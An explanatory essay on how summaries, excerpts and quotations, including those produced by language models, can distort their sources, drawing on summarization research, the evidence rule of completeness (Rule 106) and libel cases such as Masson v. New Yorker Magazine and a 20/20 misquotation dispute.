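# Keeping quotations and summaries faithful to their context when AI models compress sources

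## How shortening a text can change what it says

Summaries, quotations and excerpts let a reader learn what a text contains without reading all of it. Editors, clerks and students have long made them. People now also use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize articles, pick quotations out of reports and answer questions from collections of documents. The text, speech or recording being shortened is the *source*. A *compression* is any shortened version of the source, whether an excerpt, a quotation or a summary. An *excerpt* is a part of the source reproduced word for word without the rest.

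An invented source will serve for the examples. Suppose a bridge inspector writes to a town council:

> The old bridge is safe for cars as long as the 30 km/h limit holds. Two of its nine cables show rust, which is normal at their age. Your engineer thinks the bridge should close. I disagree, and so do the four colleagues I asked.

A newspaper with room for one sentence about this letter can misreport it in several ways, some of which use only the inspector's own words.

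### Three ways a model shortens a source

The simplest operation is selection, in which the model copies some sentences and drops the others. In paraphrase, it restates the content in new words. Researchers call these extractive and abstractive summarization. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) reports that extraction has the better reputation because earlier studies found that the more a summary copies, the more faithful it tends to be. But copying preserves only the wording within each sentence, not the context around it. If a summary keeps only the first and last sentences of the letter, the inspector's "I disagree" seems to contradict his own statement that the bridge is safe for cars.

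The third operation is retrieval. When someone asks a question about a large collection of documents, a search step finds passages that look relevant, and the model then writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on tying generated text to evidence and found that searching before writing was the most common design.

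Searching a source also compresses it, because a caveat in a passage that the search misses cannot reach the answer. Summaries can affect which passages the search finds. In the medical question-answering system that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *Verifiable by Construction*, a language model reads summaries of a clinical guideline's sections to choose which sections to use. If a summary leaves out the one exception that matters to the question, the model may not select that section.

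Many systems retrieve text, paraphrase it, and attach a reference or a quotation. A quotation shows readers the evidence directly, while a reference only tells them where it should be, so they have to look it up. Quoting is still rarer in research. Schreieder and colleagues found citations in 75% of the papers they reviewed and quotations in 13%.

### Why quotation marks do not guarantee copying

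A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, a chapter of an online course, explains the procedure, and Anthropic (2025) describes its model, Claude, as writing "one word at a time." By default, the model composes a quotation by the same process as the paraphrase around it. When the source is in its input, the model will usually give the source's next word a high probability, so the quotation is usually correct.

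An early system shows the mechanics. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to write an answer and a supporting quotation as a single string, answer first. In their notation, where *c* stands for the documents that the search has returned:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

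In the second factor, the model generates the quotation after the answer, so it is looking for words to fit a claim it has already made. The team said their method did not try to guarantee that the quotation reflected the model's reason for the claim. After a short round of training, the largest model copied quotations perfectly about three times in four. To get exact quotations every time, the team had to constrain the sampling so that, inside a quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage of the retrieved document.

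Models have since become much better at copying text exactly. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues told fourteen recent models to quote verbatim, the larger ones almost always did, but some small ones still often failed. The researchers add that instructing a model to quote verbatim does not guarantee that it will.

Developers can also have software copy quotations directly from the document, so that the model never rewrites them. The software developer Simon Willison describes this pattern, which Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* feature works similarly. Software splits a plain-text document into sentences, the model outputs a citation in a fixed format, and the software converts that citation into the source's own text and the positions of its first and last characters. Anthropic says these citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the documents.

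This settles the wording, but the model still chooses which passage to cite. If the letter were split into sentences, a citation could not stop after "safe for cars," because the speed limit is in the same sentence. The citation could still consist only of "Your engineer thinks the bridge should close."

### Verbatim, supported, faithful

Three terms describe what a compression can get right, and they are easy to run together.

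A *verbatim quotation* consists of words in quotation marks that match the source, apart from marked omissions and trivial formatting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues turn this into a check that software can run. A quotation passes if it appears in the cited section character for character, differs only in such things as capitals and minor symbols, or has an ellipsis in the middle. The check is reliable and takes little compute because it doesn't require understanding the text, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a harmless ellipsis from a harmful one. For example, "The old bridge is safe … as long as the 30 km/h limit holds" passes because it matches the letter on both sides of the ellipsis, even though the omitted words were "for cars."

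A source *supports* a claim when a careful reader of the source would accept the claim on that basis alone. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal definition. A passage P supports a statement *s* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, *s*." In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never states his age, so support allows for inference. The claim must also be complete enough to judge. "He was 25 years old" fails because nobody can tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it lacks a date.

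How much a reader may bring along is less clear. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article which reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A model's summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. Anyone who follows golf knows that the jacket goes to the winner and will call the sentence supported, while other readers have no way to tell from the article. Ding and colleagues give such sentences a class of their own. With D for the document, E for knowledge of the world and ⊨ for "logically implies," a sentence *s* belongs to it when

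D ⊭ *s*, but (E ∪ D) ⊨ *s*.

Whether a claim is supported can also depend on whether the reader has the full source or only the quotation. Menick and colleagues told their raters to count an answer as supported only if the quoted evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, without any extra information. For example, the full letter supports the claim "The bridge is safe for cars at up to 30 km/h," but the quotation "The old bridge is safe for cars" does not, because a reader who sees only the quotation cannot check the part about speed.

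In summarization research, a summary is *faithful* if its source supports everything in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document, though they allow paraphrase and sound inference. Some of the unsupported passages they found misused material from the article. For example, one summary described Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, as a former mayor. Other passages added information from outside the article, such as the correct year of the election, 2016, which the article did not give. By this definition, the date is true but unfaithful, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the mistake. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, counting a summary sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially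 entails every factual claim in it.

Human checking is slow, so researchers often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades text. In experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the judge receives the question, one sentence of the answer and the quotations attached to that sentence, and returns one of four verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, uses a judge to compare a digest with the entries it condenses. The judge's prompt describes the task as "a hallucination check, not a completeness check."

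That phrase marks the limit of faithfulness in general. The test starts from each statement in the summary and looks for its support in the source. It never starts from the source and looks for what has gone missing. Two one-sentence reports of the letter show how a text can pass one of these tests and still mislead:

- The inspector writes that "the old bridge is safe for cars."
- An engineer thinks the bridge should close.

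The first is verbatim, but it misleads anyone who drives across at 60. A strict judge with the whole letter might catch this, since the inspector called the bridge safe only on a condition. The letter fully supports the second, so no judge that applies the definition correctly could object to it. But a reader who knows only that sentence will guess that the inspector wrote in favor of closing the bridge, when he and four colleagues argue against it.

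### Six distortions

Court cases, press disputes and machine-learning experiments keep producing the same few distortions. Applied to the letter, they look like this:

- Altered words: the inspector calls the bridge "barely safe for cars."
- Wrong speaker: the inspector thinks the bridge should close.
- Joined passages: "Two of its nine cables show rust … the bridge should close."
- Lost qualifier: the bridge is safe for cars.
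- Widened scope: the bridge is safe for all traffic at up to 30 km/h.
- Shifted balance: two cables show rust, and an engineer thinks the bridge should close.

A *qualifier* is a condition, caveat, comparison or limit on scope that changes how a statement should be read. *Context loss* means keeping a statement while dropping the qualifiers or surrounding text that a reader needs to understand it.

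Altered words are the easiest of the six to detect, because software can compare the strings. Not every altered word does harm, and in libel law the U.S. Supreme Court asks whether the change materially alters the meaning. Lost qualifiers are harder to detect, partly because of how researchers have scored citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search tools, criticizes earlier benchmarks for sorting citations into supported and unsupported. It argues that typical distortions lie between the two, where the source contains the claim but the answer drops a critical qualifier, reverses the direction or ties the claim to a side issue. The study uses a five-level scale instead.

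A shortened text may shift the balance of its source without containing a false sentence. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a paper on news previews that mislead through omission, compares the framing of misleading headlines with that of the full context and finds a fairly high overlap, about 0.56. The headlines rarely change the topic but distort the perspective or the implication, so a reader who checks only that the headline matches the article's subject will find nothing wrong.

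### Every summary leaves something out

Leaving out details does not in itself make a summary misleading. Another report of the letter might read: "The old bridge is safe for cars at up to 30 km/h, according to its inspector, though the council's engineer thinks it should close." This omits the cables, the rust and the four colleagues, but those details would not change most readers' picture of the bridge or the dispute. A rule against all omissions would forbid summaries altogether, so a checker needs some way to tell this sentence from the misleading ones.

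Securities law draws a similar line between silence and half-truths, most recently in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Investors sued Macquarie, which owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, because it had not discussed a coming international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel. The Court held that silence alone did not violate the rule they relied on. That rule covers half-truths, which are true statements that lack a critical qualification. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Another half-truth it cited was a seller mentioning two new roads planned near a property but not a third that might cut through it. Under the rule, a court must first identify what the speaker said, then ask whether the missing fact was needed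 to keep those words from misleading.

The same order works for a summary. "An engineer thinks the bridge should close" is misleading without the inspector's disagreement because it suggests that the engineer's view is undisputed. Leaving out the rust does not make the sentence about the speed limit misleading in the same way.

The analogy is not exact, because a company that files no report has made no statement, whereas a summary always implies that its points were the ones worth keeping. Readers therefore assume that whatever it leaves out mattered less. The effect also depends on the reader, since the same sentence about the bridge may serve a motorist well but mislead a truck driver.

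The U.S. Supreme Court contrasts the rule on half-truths with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which also creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, whether or not their absence makes anything else misleading. That works because the required facts are listed in advance. No such list exists for a letter about a bridge, or for most of the documents that people ask a model to shorten, so the checker has to work out from the source which omissions change the meaning of what remains.

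## The rule of completeness in evidence law

Lawyers choose which parts of a statement a jury hears, so trial judges regularly have to decide whether an omission changes the meaning of what remains. Capra and Richter (2020) give an example in *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*. In a murder trial, a police witness testifies that the defendant admitted buying the murder weapon, but leaves out that the defendant also said, in the same statement, that he had sold the gun months before the killing. The testimony is true, but a juror who hears only this will assume the defendant admitted to owning the gun on the day of the murder.

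The words about the sale are the *completing passage*, the part of the source that an excerpt needs in order not to mislead. Rule 106 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, lets the defendant's lawyer insist that the jury hear it. Until December 2023, some federal courts would have excluded the passage even if the judges agreed that the testimony was misleading.

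### The elements of Rule 106

The rule applies when a party "introduces all or part of a statement." The word "all" covers a document that misleads even when the jury hears it in full, because its meaning depends on another document. New York's Field Code of 1850, the first attempt to put the principle into a statute, provided that when one side reads out a letter, the other may present the reply.

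Rule 106 applies only where a party "has created a misimpression about the statement" and the other side offers something that corrects it, according to the official note of the advisory committee that drafts the federal evidence rules (reprinted in Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, *Evidence*, 2023). The misimpression has to concern the statement itself. In the gun example, the jurors would be wrong about what the man told the police, which is enough to trigger the rule whether or not he really sold the gun. A party who only has contrary evidence has to present it in the usual order.

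Additional material is admitted if it "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time." Bouck (2025) finds in *Two Rules of Completeness* that the first draft would have admitted anything relevant to the excerpt. The committee's reporter, who wrote that draft, thought a fairness standard would give judges too much discretion. The committee later adopted fairness anyway, taking the word from the rule on reading out depositions in civil cases. The Department of Justice objected that the standard was vague and asked to limit it to the same document and the same subject matter, but the committee and the Supreme Court rejected the proposal.

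Only an adverse party can invoke the rule. Witnesses and jurors can't, and even the person who made the statement has no right to complete it unless they are also a party to the case.

The opposing lawyer can interrupt to have the completing passage introduced "at that time." In American trials each side presents its evidence in turn, so without this provision the defendant in the gun example might have to wait for cross-examination or for his own side's case. The original committee worried that a later correction might not undo the first impression. Many judges also allow completion later, and the 2023 note leaves them free to do so.

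### How much of the source comes in

Nineteenth-century English judges gave two answers to the question of how much more of a conversation a party could put in evidence after the other side had used some of his words, and American courts inherited both. In *The Queen's Case* (1820), the judges said he could put in everything else he had said in the same conversation that related to the subject of the lawsuit. In *Prince v. Samo* (1838), the court allowed only as much as would qualify or explain the words already in evidence. Bouck calls these the broad and the narrow standard.

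Suppose one side reads the jury the sentence "Your engineer thinks the bridge should close" from the inspector's letter about the old bridge. Under the narrow standard, the other side could add "I disagree, and so do the four colleagues I asked." Under the broad standard, it could also add what the letter says about the rust and the speed limit, since the whole letter is about the bridge.

American courts have mostly preferred the narrow standard. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading treatise on evidence, favored it because he feared that lawyers would use completion to bring in material that the jury should not hear. But he admitted that nobody could say exactly where an utterance ends, and he doubted that courts could find a fixed test. He thought the unit was "the whole of thought" rather than the paragraph or the page. Courts have disagreed about where to stop. In 1862 New York's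 highest court let a party complete a remark about who owned some property with a second remark about whose debt lay on it, but a Missouri judge wrote in 1890 that he could not see how the second remark explained the first.

A few jurisdictions are more willing to admit the rest of a statement, at least for confessions. A Georgia statute gives the other party a right to "the whole admission and all the conversation connected therewith," and a special rule in U.S. military courts lets the accused introduce the rest of a confession. But even in Georgia, judges have said that the added material must be necessary to qualify, explain or give context to what the jury has heard.

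Some appeals courts have broken the fairness standard into parts. One is the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma and five other states. The Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Simon Velazquez Hernandez* (2026) lists four factors for a trial judge to consider:

1. whether the omitted passage explains the evidence already admitted;
2. whether it puts that evidence in context;
3. whether it avoids misleading the jury itself;
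4. whether it ensures that the jury can understand the evidence fairly and impartially.

The sale of the gun meets all four factors. In closer cases the list is less decisive than it seems, because the second and fourth factors largely restate the question. The Department of Justice had a point, since the same opinion quotes a treatise that calls the limits of the fairness standard "rather vague" and the discretion of trial judges "enormous."

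The third factor exists because a completing passage can mislead too. Adding more of the source can also hurt the person who asks for it. In *United States v. Williston* (2017), the case the four factors come from, prosecutors played parts of an interrogation video in which a murder suspect's face looked remorseless. The defense wanted to add segments in which he cried. The trial judge refused these but offered to play the entire video, and the defense declined because other parts were damaging. The Tenth Circuit upheld the ruling.

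### A letter about a plane crash

The misleading excerpts in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) came from a letter. A Navy training plane had crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing the flight instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Her husband, John Rainey, also a Navy flight instructor, sued the manufacturer, arguing that the engine had lost power. The manufacturer blamed the pilots.

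Some months after the crash, Rainey had written to the Navy's investigator to dispute the findings. He argued at length, using the eyewitness accounts and the wreckage, that the most probable cause was a loss of power. At trial, the manufacturer's lawyer called Rainey as a witness and asked whether he had written in the letter that his wife tried to cancel the flight, partly because her student was tired, and that one of the two pilots made an abrupt hard turn when another plane came into view. Rainey agreed that he had. When his own lawyer asked whether he had also written in the letter that loss of power was the most probable cause, the judge stopped the questioning on the ground that it called for an opinion.

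Both excerpts were accurate, and neither had lost a qualifier, but the jury did not hear the conclusion that the letter was written to defend. The Supreme Court thought jurors could plausibly have inferred that Rainey didn't believe there had been a power failure when he wrote the letter and came up with the theory later, for the lawsuit. It held, seven to two on this point, that the trial judge was wrong to cut off the question. The two dissenters accepted the principle of completeness but thought Rainey's lawyer had not explained his argument clearly enough for the judge to follow.

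The Court did not apply Rule 106. It reasoned that when only another part of a document can prevent a distortion, that part is relevant and therefore admissible under the ordinary rules of relevance. Bouck concludes that this reasoning makes the narrow standard redundant, so Rule 106 must cover something broader. But relevance alone would not have let Rainey's lawyer interrupt, and it does not generally overcome other objections to evidence, so Rule 106 is not redundant even on the narrow reading. The committee's 2023 note also states that the rule applies only in narrow circumstances.

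### The hearsay problem and the 2023 amendment

The objection that caused the most trouble was hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but they exempt a party's statements when the opposing party offers them. Prosecutors can therefore introduce what a defendant told the police, but the defendant can't introduce his own words. In the gun example, the prosecution could introduce the defendant's statement about buying the gun and then object to his statement about selling it.

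The defendant could testify about the sale himself, but prosecutors could then cross-examine him and bring up his criminal record. In a case that reached the Colorado Supreme Court (2024), the trial judge ruled that the defendant, McLaughlin, could present his omitted statements to the jury only by testifying, which would have exposed him to questions about earlier felony convictions. He chose not to testify, and the jury convicted him without hearing the statements. The state's high court held that under Colorado's version of the rule, prosecutors cannot create a misleading impression by leaving out statements that the jury ought in fairness to consider.

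Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about whether the rule of completeness overrides the hearsay rule. Capra and Richter sort their decisions into three groups. Some courts held that it does. In *United States v. Haddad* (1993), police had found marijuana and a pistol near each other in a man's apartment. He said that he knew about the marijuana but not about the gun. The jury, which had to decide whether he knowingly possessed the gun, heard only that he knew about the marijuana. The Seventh Circuit held that the jury should also have heard his denial, because admitting to the drugs suggested that he knew about the gun near them.

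Other courts sustained the hearsay objection. In *United States v. Adams* (2013), prosecutors accused a state judge of conspiring to buy votes and of helping to appoint corrupt election officials. In a recorded phone call, a cooperating witness told him that a grand jury had asked her whether he had appointed her as an election officer. He laughed and repeated the question, she said yes, and he replied, "I don't really have any authority to appoint anybody." Prosecutors played the call without that reply, so he seemed to accept what she said. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the presentation was unfair, but its own precedents barred a remedy.

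The Fourth Circuit has ruled both ways on whether a party can use hearsay to complete evidence. In 1988 it let the government complete a witness's grand jury testimony over the defense's hearsay objection. In 2014 it refused to let a defendant in a terrorism case supplement a video that prosecutors had shown with his own posts, including one suggesting that he did not support terrorists.

A third approach, which goes back to Wigmore, let jurors use the completing passage to understand what the speaker had said, but not as evidence that the passage was true. This works for Rainey's letter, where the question was what he had written, but it works badly for the defendant who said he bought the gun and then sold it. If jurors may not treat his statement as evidence that he sold the gun, he is still left with an admission that he bought the murder weapon and no evidence to counter it.

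Paul Grimm, a federal judge, pushed for a change, and the advisory committee spent four years on it. In its 2021 report, reproduced in the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *Agenda* (2025), the committee reasoned that a party who misleads the jury with part of a statement forfeits the right to keep out the part that would correct it. The amendment, which took effect on December 1, 2023, added one sentence to Rule 106 that lets the adverse party complete the statement "over a hearsay objection." Jurors may treat the completing passage as true in some circumstances, and the committee gave the sale of the gun as an example.

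The amendment also extended Rule 106 to every kind of statement, including unrecorded speech and sign language. The old text covered only writings and recordings, so it excluded an unrecorded confession to a police officer. The original drafters had cited "practical reasons" for this limit, presumably because people argue about what somebody said. Most courts worked around the gap with other rules, but the committee thought it unreasonable to expect lawyers to find the right one in the middle of a trial. A party who wants to add unrecorded words still has to produce admissible evidence that somebody said them, and the judge can refuse the addition if that proves too difficult.

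State courts follow their own rules, which still vary. The Vermont Supreme Court's *Order Promulgating Amendments to Rule 106 of the Vermont Rules of Evidence* (2025) adopts the sentence on hearsay but keeps the limit to writings and recordings. Oregon's rule does not override the hearsay rule. Library of Defense, a website for Oregon defense lawyers, repeats lawyer Brett Allin's example of a suspect who protests, "They're saying I shot the sheriff! I didn't shoot the sheriff!" Allin argues that Oregon's approach could let prosecutors introduce the words "I shot the sheriff" and keep out the rest. The Oregon Supreme Court agreed to hear his case and scheduled argument for March 2026.

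### When courts refuse

The rule of completeness does not give a defendant the right to put in the whole source. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), police found a loaded gun in the console of a rental car. The driver first said he knew nothing about it, but later admitted it was his and signed a sworn confession. Prosecutors introduced only the confession, and the driver argued that the jury should also hear the denial. The Second Circuit disagreed because the denial was self-serving and did not explain the confession or change its meaning. The advisory committee cited this decision in 2023 as an example of what the amendment leaves unchanged.

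Whether Rule 106 lets in omitted words depends on how they bear on the quoted ones, not on whether they help the speaker. "I sold it months ago" was just as self-serving as the driver's denial, but it limits what a listener can infer from "I bought it" about the day of the murder. The driver's "I know nothing about it," followed later by "it's mine," shows that he changed his story. A jury might well want to know this when deciding how far to trust the confession, but the defense has to bring it out by some means other than Rule 106.

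In a case from the siege at Waco, Texas, a man had admitted putting on battle dress and picking up guns as federal agents approached, but had denied firing. The Fifth Circuit did not require prosecutors to include the denial when they presented the admission. He was on trial for using *or carrying* a firearm during a violent crime, so the jury could convict him without deciding whether he fired. But anyone who hears only the admission may well picture him shooting. Whether the omission was misleading depended on what the jury had to decide, and a newspaper reader who wanted to know whether he fired would have needed the denial.

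The Tenth Circuit applied the amended text in Hernandez's case, in a decision that does not bind later courts. Police in Oklahoma City had stopped him for speeding and found nearly 17 kilograms of methamphetamine in his car. He said a man in Mexico had threatened to harm his mother unless he delivered it. At trial, the prosecution played ninety seconds of dashboard-camera footage of his reaction when an officer told him about the discovery. His lawyer wanted to play about the next two and a half minutes, in which Hernandez cried and said he was afraid for his mother, and nearly all of a ninety-minute police interview. The trial judge excluded both as hearsay.

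On appeal, Hernandez relied on Rule 106's new sentence about hearsay. The Tenth Circuit answered that the sentence helps only a party who needs the passage to correct a misleading impression, and it found no such impression here. Two officers had already told the jury that Hernandez cried and feared for his mother, and Hernandez himself had testified about the threats. The court added that Rule 106 is not a way to get in "the best" evidence for one's side.

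In closing argument, the prosecutor had used the short clip to argue that Hernandez "bowed his head" and knew what was in the car. Viewers of the longer footage might have read his face differently. But his defense was that he carried the drugs because of the threats, so the clip did not misrepresent him on the point that mattered. The reasoning also shows that a court may decide jurors do not need an omitted passage word for word if they have already learned its substance from a fair paraphrase.

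### An opponent with the whole source

Hernandez's lawyer also never mentioned Rule 106 or explained what the two recordings would correct, despite having both and telling the judge that they were important. The appeals court therefore treated the argument as forfeited and looked only for plain error. It noted that a trial judge has no duty to think of a reason for admitting evidence when the lawyer has not offered one.

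The crash trial contains an even plainer example. The Navy's investigator had written that the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another plane was "the most probable cause of the accident." In the preceding paragraph, he had cautioned that a loss of power was still possible. The trial judge admitted the conclusion and a remark that it was almost impossible to know exactly what had happened, but the caution about engine power was deleted. The U.S. Supreme Court found nothing in the record to explain the deletion. Because Rainey's side had never objected, the Court left the matter there, though in the same opinion it restored the missing part of his letter.

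Rule 106 depends on someone who has the full source, knows which words are missing, has a reason to care and can speak up before the jury decides. Sometimes the speaker is the only such person. At Hernandez's trial, a detective told the jury that the first thing Hernandez said in the interview was "I don't want my mother to know." That was an interpreter's mistake. Hernandez had said that he didn't want anything bad to happen to her, and the jury learned this because he testified.

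A person who asks a language model for a summary is usually in the position of a juror who hears only an excerpt. Most people ask because they have not read the source, and many never open it. The source's author might spot a distortion but is seldom there when the model answers. No opposing lawyer reads the summary first, and the reader may act on it before anyone compares it with the source.

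## Altered and misleading quotations in the press

When a lawyer reads out only part of a letter in court, the other side can use Rule 106 to interrupt with the missing words. But a person misquoted in a magazine article or documentary usually finds out after publication, and can then ask for a correction or sue for libel. Libel suits leave a good record of how quotations go wrong, because a judge has to compare the published quotation with what the speaker said.

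### Forty hours of tape

In 1982 the journalist Janet Malcolm began interviewing Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freudian psychology. *The New Yorker* published her two-part article about him in December 1983, and it came out as a book the next year. Malcolm quoted Masson at length. A *Boston Globe* reviewer wrote that he emerged as a "grandiose egotist" and that this portrait came from "his own words" rather than from Malcolm.

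Masson complained to the *New York Times Book Review* that the book was distorted. Malcolm replied that Masson had said everything she quoted, "almost word for word," and that she had changed only his syntax. She offered to play the editors her tapes if they had forty or fifty hours to spare.

Masson sued for libel. The tapes supported Malcolm on several of the passages he had complained about, and those were dropped from the case. The wording of the six that remained appears nowhere in the recordings, which run to more than forty hours. Malcolm said that she had not taped some conversations, which took place on walks, in cars and at her home, and that she had typed up her notes and thrown away the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

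*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) reached the U.S. Supreme Court before any trial. At that stage judges must resolve disputed facts in favor of the person suing, so the justices assumed that Malcolm had altered the quotations deliberately or recklessly. The decision therefore settles the legal consequences if a writer does this, but not whether Malcolm did.

| In the article | On the tapes | Could a jury find it false? |
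|---|---|---|
| To two senior colleagues he was "like an intellectual gigolo" | To them he was "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library "alone is priceless"; at another point, talk of "great parties" | Yes, but a closer question |
| He chose the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
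| On a harsh remark in a lecture: "I don't know why I put it in" | On the same remark: "I really believe it" | Yes |
| Analysts will call him the greatest analyst "who ever lived" after Freud | "I hold a position that no other analyst holds, including, alas, Freud" | Yes |
| He refused to keep quiet when told it was "the honorable thing to do" | He refused when told it was honorable, would "save face" and might get him rehired | Yes |

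### Interpretation inside quotation marks

Two lower courts had ruled for Malcolm. They held that an altered quotation was protected if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said.

The phrase came from earlier cases about writers who had to describe something ambiguous. In one, a *Consumer Reports* reviewer had tried to describe the sound of a pair of loudspeakers. In another, *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), a magazine reported on a government commission's account of police brutality but left out the important qualifier that the incident was an allegation from a civil complaint. The Supreme Court still overturned the libel judgment, because the commission itself had been unclear about whether it believed the allegation, and a writer who interprets an ambiguous source needs some room for error.

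In Masson's case the U.S. Supreme Court refused to give quotations the same leeway. Quotation marks indicate that readers are getting the speaker's statement and can judge it for themselves. If writers could put their own interpretations inside the marks, readers couldn't distinguish them from the speaker's statements, and people in the news would become more wary of talking to reporters. American libel law therefore gives more leeway to a paraphrase of an ambiguous source than to a quotation. If Malcolm had thought that Masson's stories made him sound like an intellectual gigolo, it would have been legally safer for her to say so in her own voice.

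The Court described two ways in which an invented quotation can injure someone. It can attribute a false fact to the speaker, as when a newspaper quotes an official admitting to a criminal conviction that never happened. It can also suggest an attitude that the speaker doesn't hold. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made it up, it could have harmed Lennon whether or not the comparison was accurate. Similarly, being quoted as boasting about his skill as an analyst might hurt Masson however good he was.

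The Court added that people readily believe a quotation in which someone condemns himself, because speakers rarely say such things unless they are true. It borrowed this reasoning from the law of evidence, which admits confessions for the same reason, and cited no research on readers.

### A material change in meaning

Masson argued that a writer who knowingly prints words the speaker did not use, except to correct grammar or syntax, has published a knowing falsehood. The Court thought this rule would outlaw ordinary journalism, because reporters who work from notes reconstruct what people said, and even those with a recording have to add punctuation and make rambling speech readable. The justices saw no way to separate this cleaning up from other changes except by asking what the words convey to a reasonable reader.

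The Court held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement." That meaning includes what the manner of speaking reveals about the speaker. The Court also quoted an older version of the test, which depends on whether the published words would have "a different effect on the mind of the reader" than the truth would have.

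The passage about the name Moussaieff was the only one in which the Court found no material change. On tape, Masson explained that his grandfather had dropped the name in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took it back as a return to his roots, but his wife objected that nobody could pronounce or spell it, and they settled on using it as a middle name. Malcolm reduced his reasons to "it sounded better." The Court thought she had conveyed the gist, that he had taken an abandoned family name as his middle name. That is a fair judgment of whether the change could damage his reputation. But it would have badly misled a reader interested in why families recover Jewish names, because the printed quotation replaced a reason that was mostly about ancestry with one about sound.

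The gigolo passage was based on something Masson did say. He told Malcolm that a girlfriend enjoyed his company in his room but found him embarrassing in public, and that two senior colleagues, Kurt Eissler and Anna Freud, had treated him much the same way. The phrase "intellectual gigolo" adds to this story, even though it looks like a neat summary. It suggests a person who gives up intellectual integrity for money or some other gain, and nothing in the taped story accuses Masson of that.

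The last passage in the table most resembles the omissions that Rule 106 covers. Eissler had fired Masson and wanted him to say nothing about it. In the article, Eissler tells him that silence is the honorable thing, and Masson comments, "Well, he had the wrong man." The comment is on the tape, word for word. However, Malcolm had left out thirty-five words between "the honorable thing to do" and the comment. In them, Eissler says that Masson would save face, and that the Archives might take him back in a few years if he accepted the decision quietly and humbly. The cut makes Masson seem to admit that he is not the man to do something honorable, when on the tape he is turning down a deal. The trial judge had called the cut an editorial decision that courts should leave alone, but the Supreme Court thought a jury could find it both false and defamatory.

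To get to trial, Masson needed both a material change and evidence that Malcolm knew of the changes or was reckless about them. The Court found enough evidence of this. Malcolm had the tapes and no tight deadline, she had told the magazine's editor-in-chief that every quotation came from the recordings, and her accounts of the unrecorded conversations had not always been consistent.

### "Lie a little, but not too much"

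Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, agreed that five of the passages could go to a jury but rejected the majority's test, complaining that under it the reporter "may lie a little, but not too much." He argued that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the speaker used them. If the reporter knows that the speaker didn't, the quotation is a known falsehood, even if the meaning stays the same.

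White did not think that every misquoted person should win. If Malcolm had invented a remark about contact lenses, he wrote, a judge should dismiss the case because the remark could not hurt Masson's reputation. He would have treated harm and falsity as separate questions. He also pointed out that reporters who cannot remember the exact words could leave off the quotation marks.

White's rule suits a language model better than it suits a reporter with a notebook. The majority tolerated small changes largely because memory is imperfect and speech has to be turned into print. Neither reason applies to a model that has a written source in its input. But software that enforced his rule would flag minor changes, such as "it sounded better", as well as serious ones, such as the gigolo remark.

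Two juries heard the case. In 1993 the first found for Masson but could not agree on damages, so the judge ordered a new trial. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, the second jury decided that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless. She won in 1994, almost eleven years after the article appeared.

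### A preacher's parable

In March 2007 the ABC program *20/20* broadcast a report about wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, introduced a clip of one of them, Frederick Price, with the words "boasts that." The program then cut to Price in the middle of a sermon, saying, "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht." He went on to list a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. "At least he tells people about it," Stossel said.

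Price had spoken every word, but in the sermon he was playing an imaginary man who owned all these things and was spiritually unfulfilled. The program attributed the character's words to Price himself. Price objected, and in May ABC broadcast a retraction in which Stossel said that the program had believed Price was talking about himself. Stossel admitted using the quotation out of context and apologized, but Price sued anyway.

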